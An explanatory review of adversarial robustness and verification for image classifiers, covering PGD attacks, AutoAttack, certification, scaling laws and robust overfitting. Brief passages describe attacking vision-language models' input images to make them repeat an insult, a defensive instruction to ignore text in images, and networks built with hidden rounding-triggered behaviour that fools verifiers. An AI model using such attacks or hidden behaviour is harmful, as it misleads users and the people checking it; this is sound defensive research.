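# How adversarial robustness and neural network verification scale across tasks, datasets and compute budgets

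## What do adversarial robustness and verification mean, and how are they measured?

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. An altered input that makes the model err is called an adversarial example. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that compute a score for each label on a fixed list and assign the image the highest-scoring label. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could change a classifier's answer. Some later work builds defences, mainly by training networks on attacked images. Other work, called neural network verification, tries to prove that no alteration up to a given size can change a network's answer on a given input.

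### What the attacker may change

A claim of robustness needs a limit on the attack, because an attacker who could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would beat any classifier. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines this limit as a set of allowed changes to each input. This set is the threat model, and it usually contains every change up to a maximum size, called the perturbation budget ε (epsilon). The attacker usually also has full knowledge of the network, including its weights.

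One way to measure the size of a change to an image is the ℓ∞ norm (read "ell-infinity"), which is the largest change to any single number in the image. A digital colour picture holds three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Under a budget of 8/255, an attacker may change each number by up to 8, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. (Researchers write the budget as a fraction because they rescale the range to run from 0 to 1, where eight levels come to about 0.031.) The attacker may change every number at once. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and with 17 permitted whole values for each, there are too many permitted pictures to check one by one, since their count is about 3,780 digits long.

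The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common budget here is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. The attacker can use all of it to change one number by 127 levels, or spread it evenly over all 3,072 and change each by little more than two. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every number by the full 8/255 covers an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 budget, so a score under one norm is a poor guide to the score under the other.

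Both budgets assume that a change this small leaves the true label intact, and it usually does. But *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at 8/255 roughly a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The estimate comes from showing people the small images that had fooled the paper's best network. The human study was small, but if the estimate is about right, 100% accuracy is the wrong target at that budget.

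Robustness in this sense is also narrow, because a network can keep its answer steady near ordinary photographs and still draw the line between categories where people would not. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images that made pairs of robust classifiers disagree and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched the human choices about half the time, which is chance, while the majority view of other participants matched them about 85% of the time.

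### Training against an attack

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to make its average loss small. The loss L is a number that measures how wrong the output is for an image x with label y. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst allowed version of each image instead. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

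Here δ is a change to the image, S is the set of allowed changes, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. If somebody could solve the inner problem exactly, and the loss came out small for every image, no allowed attack would succeed. For networks of useful size nobody can, so training relies on an approximation, and the usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of it reads:

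new x = Π [ x + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x) ]

The gradient shows whether raising each number in the image would raise or lower the loss, and how strongly. The sign function keeps only the direction. The attack then moves each number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π moves any number that has left the allowed range back into it.

Bartoldson and colleagues train with ten such steps of 2/255, from a random starting point inside the 8/255 budget. Suppose the random start moves the earlier red value of 120 to 125. If the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 127. A second positive gradient would take it to 129, which is out of bounds, so the projection returns it to 128. Ten steps of two levels are enough to cross the 16-level range, so the attack can still succeed from a bad start. Training then updates the network's weights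 using the attacked image.

### Three ways of counting correct answers

Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. A PGD attack finds adversarial examples for 32 of the 90, which leaves 58. A stronger attack finds them for six more, so the robust accuracy under that attack is 52%. A program called a verifier then tries to prove, for each of the 52 remaining images, that no allowed change alters the network's label. It succeeds for 40, so the certified accuracy is 40%.

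True robustness lies somewhere between 40 and 52. For the 12 images in the gap, the attack found no adversarial example, but the verifier could not prove that none exists. Robust accuracy is an upper bound because the attack may have missed an adversarial example. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, since the verifier's estimates may have been too coarse to prove that an image is robust even when it is. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified methods, describes attacks and verifiers as approaching the same quantity from two sides.

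The gap between robust accuracy under attack and certified accuracy varies widely. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a robust accuracy of 93.96% and a proven lower bound of 93.32% for a handwritten-digit network trained with provability in mind, a gap of only 0.64 percentage points. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compares several verifiers on a small colour-image network, where attacks put the upper bound at 55.5%. With the same network and perturbation budget, certified accuracy ranged from 7.5% to 49% depending on the verifier. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a weak verifier, just as a high robust accuracy may reflect a weak attack.

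### Weak attacks and the standard test

For years, weak attacks led researchers to overestimate defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven owed their apparent strength to broken gradients. Some passed the image through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient, so PGD had no direction to follow and stalled, even though adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues got around this by computing the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing, which was accurate enough to guide the attack. Six of the seven defences failed completely and the seventh failed partly; four ended at 0% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on broken gradients, kept 47% accuracy on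 small colour images.

Their paper also lists signs of a bad test, such as when an attack that ignores gradients beats one that uses them, or when a larger budget does not produce more successes.

Even without broken gradients, plain PGD can overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein traced this to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On one network with 81.3% clean accuracy, an attack using cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, while the combined attack that Croce and Hein proposed reduced it to 40.2%.

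That combination, called AutoAttack, includes two versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not fade as confidence grows. It also includes FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the answer, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The settings are fixed, so a defender cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

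For adversarially trained networks, measured accuracy tends to be only modestly lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Reznik and colleagues list four such classifiers for large photographs. The weakest drops from 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD to 42.2% under AutoAttack, and the strongest from 63.9% to 62.3%. These figures come from 1,000 images, as is common for a test that needs a lot of computation, so each has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

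In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) turned AutoAttack into a public leaderboard with fixed datasets and budgets. They admit only networks that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying, because AutoAttack is unreliable on the rest. This excludes randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. They also flag any entry where Square Attack improves on the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points. Such a gap had appeared before, in a network whose published robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack and then to 7.4% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times.

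In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard, the newest from 2024. RobustBench is therefore more useful as a common standard for comparing models than as a guide to the current state of the art.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so easy to detect that a real system would reject them. This is a fair point about attackers who ignore the detector, but it is less convincing for those who know about it, since one of the methods that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 was a detector. A more practical worry is that an attack's strength can depend on the code library used to run it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of all attacks pooled, and the same self-adjusting PGD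 scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Anyone who tested a defence with the second library would have overestimated its robustness.

### What a proof covers

Even the strongest attack cannot show that adversarial examples are absent, but a verifier can, because it reasons about every input in a region at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard query as a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The verifier may prove the property, return a counterexample or run out of time. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, 0 for no answer and −150 for a wrong answer.

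That penalty protects soundness, which means that a verifier never declares a false property proved. Certified accuracy is meaningless without it. A verifier is complete if it settles every query given enough time. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed ranges for a network's outputs, and return "unknown" when the ranges are too wide to decide. Complete verifiers keep splitting the query into smaller cases until they can decide, but on large networks they often hit the time limit first. Randomised smoothing instead gives a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%.

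A sound proof about a network as a mathematical function may not hold when the network runs on a computer, because computers round numbers and the order of operations can change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that these rounding differences trigger, and the networks misled every verifier tested. This requires someone to sabotage the network, so it is a poor reason to distrust certificates in general, but it matters to anyone verifying a network from an untrusted source.

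### The benchmarks, and three ways to leave them

Five image datasets carry most of the results in this field.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Training images | Images for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
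| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | reduced photographs | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | full photographs | usually cropped to 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 |

Perturbation budgets vary by dataset. RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. MNIST tests often use 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR budget, which is feasible because the digits are almost pure black and white. A robust accuracy of 60% therefore means something different in each row of the table.

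Researchers developed most defences and verifiers on the settings in the first two rows. Other settings can differ in task, such as finding objects in a street scene or answering questions in text instead of naming the object in a small picture. They can also differ in data, with more classes and larger images, or far fewer examples than the 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10. Finally, they can differ in compute, which covers the size of the network and the time and memory available for training or verifying it. These changes often occur together. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies the number of values per image by 49 and the number of classes by 100, and usually involves a larger network, so a drop in accuracy between the two does not by itself show which change caused it.

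## How much robustness do larger models and more compute buy?

Between 2018 and 2025, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 rose from 44% to about 75%. Networks got much bigger over those years, but training methods also improved. On RobustBench, Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04%, and a later network with the same architecture and no added images scores 58.04%, a gain of 14 points from better training alone.

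The effect of size is easier to see when one team trains a small and a large network the same way. The table below shows three such pairs from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. All are WideResNets, the convolutional networks that make up most of the leaderboard. The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth in layers and its width.

| Added training images | WideResNet-28-10 (36M parameters) | WideResNet-70-16 (267M parameters) | Gain in points |
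|---|---|---|---|
| real photographs (2020) | 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.1 |
| 1 million generated images (2021) | 60.73% | 64.20% | 3.5 |
| 100 million generated images (2021) | 63.38% | 66.10% | 2.7 |

Using seven times as many parameters (a network's adjustable weights) raised robustness by about three points. When the 2020 team added no images, going from WideResNet-34-20 to WideResNet-70-16 raised it by only 0.3 points. A bigger network apparently needs more data to benefit from its size, so a forecast has to account for both network size and data.

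### A formula for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues varied both model size and the amount of training data. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images each. CIFAR-10 is far too small for that, so they used images from image generators. They tried seven generator settings and measured image quality by FID, a score for how far a set of generated images differs from real ones. Lower is better, and their sets ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once.

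They then fitted a formula, called a scaling law, for the loss L on attacked test images:

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The term with N shrinks as the network grows, and the term with D shrinks as the data grow. E′ is a floor that remains however large both become. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Image quality enters through the other two:

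E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

Worse images raise the loss floor. They also make B′ smaller, so adding more of them helps less. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 training runs on the best generator's images and the two quality exponents to runs on three other sets. The formula predicted the losses on two sets they had left out of the fit.

A straight line fitted to the study's results converts loss L into robust accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. The study's best network is a good test because its 366 million parameters and 500 million training images are both outside the fitted range. For the image quality used, the three terms of the predicted loss are about 0.059, 0.074 and 0.564. They add up to 0.697, which gives a predicted accuracy of 73.5%. The network's measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%.

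That precision is partly luck, because the line describes accuracy under a PGD attack, which tends to be about a percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack, and the actual training run also included original CIFAR-10 photographs. Still, a formula this accurate outside the range it was fitted to is probably good enough to predict the next step or two.

### Splitting a compute budget

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs (arithmetic operations). The usual figure for language models is 6 × N × D, where D is the number of pieces of text. The multiplier is larger here mainly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many places in an image, and because the ten attack steps make each training step use about nine times as much compute.

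A fixed budget therefore fixes the product of N and D but not their ratio. The loss is lowest when 1% more parameters and 1% more images would reduce it by the same amount. Bartoldson and colleagues solved for that point and found that the best N grows as compute to the power 0.48, and the best D as compute to the power 0.52. With ten times the compute, the network should have 10^0.48 ≈ 3.0 times as many parameters and train on 10^0.52 ≈ 3.3 times as many images.

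By this standard, earlier teams had built their networks too large and trained them on too few images. A WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters had reached 70.69%. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on correspondingly more images and reached 71.59%. The smaller network also takes less than a third as much compute to run. Halving a network from the best size adds only about 10% to the training compute needed for the same loss, which is worthwhile if the network will be run often.

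The formula predicts modest gains from more compute. With ten times the compute, the 73.71% network's recipe would use about 1.1 billion parameters and 1.7 billion images, and its predicted accuracy would rise from 73.5% to 75.9%. Another tenfold increase would raise it to 77.7%. Each step removes about a quarter of the loss that size and data can still remove. For images of this quality, the loss they cannot remove limits accuracy to about 83.5%.

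With perfect generated images (an FID of 0), the floor drops to 0.48 and the ceiling rises to just under 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited images of this quality, matching human performance would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their best network took a little over 10^21 FLOPs.

### How firm is the 90% ceiling?

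The ceiling depends partly on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues chose to include a loss floor, E′, in their main formula, following earlier work on language models. They also tried a plain power law with no floor, fitted to the lowest loss at each level of compute. For one generator's images, the power law gives a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 FLOPs, which is below the main formula's floor of 0.56 for the same images. A more complex formula, in which poor image quality limits the benefit of more data, has a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, which would be a ceiling of 87% by the same conversion to accuracy.

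All three fits suggest training smaller networks on more data. Their predictions differ for networks better than any trained so far, so we can't yet tell which fit is right. The straight line used to convert loss to accuracy also fails at low loss. It gives more than 100% accuracy for any loss below about 0.34, so the true relationship must bend somewhere.

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested the ceiling with the small human study mentioned earlier. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label,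 which suggests that the attack had effectively changed the image into one of a different animal or vehicle. The others were too unclear to recognise.

If people would have labelled the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy comes to 90.46%, very close to the formula's ceiling. This looks like strong confirmation, but there are several problems with it:

- Three raters from one team is a tiny sample, and they knew what the study was about.
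- The attack was aimed at the network. Nobody attacked the raters, so 90.46% is not a human robust accuracy in the sense that 73.71% is the network's.
- The raters made mistakes on unaltered images too. They labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25% below their score on the clean originals, so they missed more than one in ten of the originals. Perhaps three of the ten missing points are therefore ordinary errors on small, blurry pictures.
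- A different network would lead the attack to different changes, which might spoil some of the 7,371 images that nobody checked. That would lower the ceiling.

The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set, which alone would put the ceiling closer to 93%. There is probably a limit below 100%, but its close match with the formula may be a coincidence.

Invalid images do not seem to explain why the network scores lower than humans. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, their network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the estimated human average also rose, from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points.

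### Do more robust networks categorise more like people?

The network and the raters often made the same mistakes, but a study by Reznik and colleagues gives reason to doubt that robust networks learn to categorize images roughly as people do, or that they do so more as they get larger. The study searched for pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers label differently.

The four classifiers used in the search did no better than chance even on pictures where all ten human judges agreed, matching the judges' choices 45% to 55% of the time. The search did not force this result, since in a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, with realistic disagreement added, that classifier matched about 86% of those choices.

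The search made the result worse than usual, though, because it targeted each classifier's own peculiarities. Reznik and colleagues therefore also tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

Among the 17 classifiers, neither parameter count nor robust accuracy was significantly linked to human agreement. The test could have missed a moderate link because the sample was small and the classifiers differed in training as well as size, but there is no sign that scaling up closes the gap.

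This is consistent with the shared mistakes on CIFAR-10, because those mistakes involved slightly altered photographs. Reznik and colleagues' pictures could differ from real photographs by more than the small changes that adversarial training covers.

### A more pessimistic scaling study

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, from 36 million to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and trained some networks with a million generated images and others with none. They then took the best result at each level of compute and fitted:

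accuracy = C × FLOPs^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01 ≈ 1.023, which would take a network from 60% to 61.4%. Since the exponent is rounded to two decimals, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. If the exponent is exactly 0.01, going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute.

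Other researchers had already passed 70% robust accuracy with far less compute. Their WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69% after 2,000 epochs (passes over a set the size of CIFAR-10) with 50 million generated images. Debenedetti and colleagues trained the same architecture with ten attack steps for 400 epochs and got 59.92%. The longer run used about five times the compute and scored nearly 11 points higher. The exponent of 0.01 therefore seems to describe how robustness improves with compute when fresh data are scarce, and it is a poor guide to robustness in general. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that their runs with generated images improved faster than those without.

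Their 59.92% result used the setup of an earlier paper that had reported 63.58%. They checked the code, architecture and settings but could not find the cause of the difference, and concluded that such recipes are brittle. This is worrying because the 3.66-point gap is larger than the gain in the table above from using seven times as many parameters. The gap may also mean that something in their own pipeline made every network perform worse. They trained each configuration only once, so there are no error bars to help decide between these explanations.

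Both scaling studies found that adding compute alone improves robustness slowly. They share an author, Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, so they are not fully independent.

### Larger images, ordinary networks and compute at answer time

Gains from scale may be unusually hard to find on CIFAR-10, because researchers have worked on it for so long. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, which contains about a billion images from the web. Under AutoAttack on ImageNet, the model beat the previous record for ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 11.4 percentage points, and the records for two other measures of perturbation size by 13 to 14 points.

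Training against attacks from the start also seems to help. Earlier teams took a finished CLIP model, which matches pictures to captions and can classify images without training on the labels in question, and briefly trained it on attacked ImageNet images. The best of these models kept 42.5% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used attacked images throughout training on web data and reached 60.0%. Its model was also larger, so it is unclear how much of the 17.5-point gain came from the method. Bartoldson's formula covers only WideResNets on CIFAR-10, so the slow gains it predicts may not apply to ImageNet.

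*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, among vision models trained without adversarial training, the rate at which several image changes fool the models falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But these changes included random noise, geometric masks and ordinary image corruptions, none of which uses the model's gradients. Ordinary training gives no protection against attacks that use gradients. OpenAI's original CLIP scores 0% in the same ImageNet test at 4/255, and the ordinarily trained WideResNet on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list also scores 0%.

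Models can also use extra compute when answering, rather than during training. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, using models that take a picture and a question and reply in text. They attacked the pictures to make the models repeat an insult, and measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the attack is harder. They then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. With the instruction, the loss rose from 12.4 to 21.1 for the model with the most adversarial training, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 for a moderately robust model. For the model with no adversarial training, the attack worked better with the instruction.

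Similarly, using more compute to reason at answer time seems to add to robustness from training but not to be a substitute for it. McDonald and colleagues cite earlier results for an OpenAI reasoning model, where the highest level of reasoning shown cut the success rate of image attacks only from 46% to 39%. In their own tests, extra reasoning helped an open model far more once they had made its image-processing part robust.

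### Have the predictions held?

In April 2026, Bartoldson's network, with 73.71% robust accuracy, still ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence that progress has stalled, because people seem to have stopped submitting after 2024.

Bunzel names a variant of the 73.71% network as the most robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. The variant adds an operation called MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's internal signals. RobustBench ranks the variant second, because an attack that works around MeanSparse's effect on gradients lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

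A better candidate for the record, missing from the list, is the 2025 result from Wu, Song and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, with 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. Earlier vision transformers had done poorly on CIFAR-10, which Wu and colleagues blame on too little data. They added 50 million generated images and switched to an optimiser (the rule for updating weights) that suits transformers. The same optimiser raised a WideResNet's score only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so the choice of architecture seems to matter.

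It matters by a modest amount, however. With equally long training, their smaller transformer reached 71.31%, against 70.69% for a WideResNet-70-16 that has three times the parameters and needs nearly twice the operations per image. The rest of the way to 74.97% took brute force:

| Vision transformer | Epochs | Approximate training cost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| smaller (ViT-B/2) | 2,000 | 1× | 71.31% |
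| larger (ViT-L/2) | 2,000 | 3× | 72.17% |
| smaller (ViT-B/2) | 6,000 | 3× | 72.52% |
| larger (ViT-L/2) | 10,000 | 16× | 74.97% |

The compute multiples below are calculated from the training speeds that Wu and colleagues give. With about three times the compute, longer training helped slightly more than a larger network, in line with the advice to train smaller networks for longer. Sixteen times the compute added 3.7 points. Bartoldson's WideResNet formula predicts a gain of about four points for the same increases in size and training length, which is a good prediction for an architecture that wasn't used to fit it.

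With generated images of the quality available in 2024, the formula predicts a maximum robust accuracy of roughly 84% on CIFAR-10. This limit remains untested because the best network is still about nine points below it.

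## How much data does robustness need?

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough for an ordinary network to label about 96% of test images correctly, but researchers have had to add tens of millions of generated images to pass 70% robust accuracy. The reason is partly mathematical, since on at least one simple problem any learning method needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate.

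### A problem where robustness provably takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a problem with two classes, in which each input is a list of d numbers. One class is centred at a point θ and the other at −θ. Each example is its class's centre plus random noise, drawn separately for each number from a bell curve. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise has a typical size of d^(1/4) times a constant. (For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, d^(1/4) is about 7.4.) Any single number is weak evidence of the class, but thousands together are strong evidence.

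Under these assumptions, one labelled example is enough to reach 1% error on unaltered inputs, with high probability. If an attacker may change each number in the input by up to ε, reaching 1% robust error takes about ε²√d examples, up to a constant factor. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that if θ is itself random, every learning method given fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples has an average robust error of nearly 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

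A rough calculation shows where √d comes from. The one-example classifier uses its example as a list of weights, multiplying each number in a new input by the matching weight and adding the products. The class centres contribute about d to that sum. An attacker who moves every number by ε against its weight lowers the sum by ε times the total size of the weights. Since the weights are mostly noise of size d^(1/4), their total size is about d^(5/4), and the attack succeeds once ε·d^(5/4) is more than d. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by √n, so the attack lowers the sum by only ε·d^(5/4)/√n, which is less than d when n exceeds ε²√d.

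The lower bound holds for every method because the best estimate of θ from a few examples is close to zero in every entry. An attacker can therefore subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other without exceeding ε, after which the learner cannot tell the two classes apart.

At the same ε, going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet raises √d from 55 to 388, so the theorem's data requirement grows sevenfold. We can't use the theorem to work out how many photographs a real classifier needs, because its constants are loose and it assumes the data come from two Gaussian distributions, which photographs do not.

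The kind of data also matters a lot. In a second problem, Schmidt and colleagues made every number either −1 or +1. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and here it is also enough for robustness to any ε below 1, because the classifier can undo the attack by first rounding each number to the nearer of the two values. MNIST digits come close to having only two values, and a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of digits a network needed to become robust, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Results on MNIST are therefore a poor guide to how much data other images require.

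Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Reaching a given robust accuracy took many more training images than reaching the same clean accuracy. Only SVHN was large enough for accuracy to level off, and clean accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy.

### The law of robustness

More data may also call for a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on how smooth a network can be if it fits its training data very closely. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. For n training examples of dimension d and a network with p parameters, the limit is, up to constants and logarithms:

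Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd / p)

A network with about n parameters can fit n examples of dimension d, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least √d. Keeping the constant small takes about nd parameters. This number is also enough, because a function with that many parameters can store all n examples and place a smooth bump at each.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the network fits the examples better than the noise should allow. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means any function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most of the data. The probability that such a function matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

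For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, which falls between the 36 million and 267 million parameters of the two WideResNets compared earlier. That agreement depends on counting every pixel value as a dimension, but images vary in far fewer ways because neighbouring pixels are closely related. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, though they expect the right value for their theorem to be higher. For ImageNet they assume a few thousand dimensions and 14 million images, and get 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than any robust ImageNet network had at the time.

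This estimate is highly speculative, as they acknowledge. Using the usual ImageNet training set of 1.28 million images cuts it to between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Also assuming 40 dimensions cuts it to about 50 million, which many existing networks exceed. The estimate depends too heavily on these assumptions to be much use for planning.

The law has other limits when applied to real data. It relates a network's fit to training images to its Lipschitz constant, whereas benchmarks measure accuracy on attacked test images. Bubeck and Sellke describe the link between these as an open problem. They also prove the law for straight-line distance, while most benchmarks use ℓ∞. Finally, reaching the size the law gives is necessary for robustness but doesn't guarantee it. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites a type of simple network that stays non-robust however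 large it gets.

The factor of d also depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption, and the guaranteed limit falls to √(n/p), without the factor of d. Peter keeps the original limit under a weaker assumption that allows more extreme data, but the proof only covers networks with up to about 16 parameters per training example. A 36-million-parameter network trained on CIFAR-10 has 720 parameters per example. For networks that large, Peter's guarantee weakens to roughly n√d / p, which about 2.8 million parameters would satisfy on CIFAR-10.

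The law is best read as a reason to expect that memorising data smoothly takes a big network. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training before the network starts fitting the noise can avoid this requirement. Other researchers had already found that early stopping works.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks rarely get worse with more training, even after they have memorised the training set. Adversarially trained networks do. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training and tracked robust accuracy under a PGD attack. At epoch 100 the training schedule cut the learning rate, the size of each weight update. Robust accuracy on test images then jumped to 56.8%, its highest point. From there it declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.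 Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the effect is severe at a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and much milder at 2/255.

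The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means testing the network during training on images set aside from the training set and keeping the version that does best. With 1,000 images set aside, Rice and colleagues got 53.1% robust accuracy on a smaller network, compared with 53.3% at the best possible stopping point. Blanking out random squares in the training images gave 51.2% at the end of training, blending pairs of images gave 50.9%, and penalising large weights gave 47% at most. Larger networks reached higher peak robust accuracy, but it still declined as training continued.

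Early stopping also changed how to interpret earlier progress. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, had reported 56.6%, well above plain adversarial training. Using the same architecture and attack, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from the plain method by stopping at the right time. When they ran TRADES to the end, it dropped to 49.4%.

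*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) later softened one of their conclusions, finding that altering the training images helps considerably when combined with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest ones. But *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training, and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. Researchers still debate the cause. A common view is that the training sets are too small, and the strongest evidence for it comes from experiments that add images.

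### Adding images without labels

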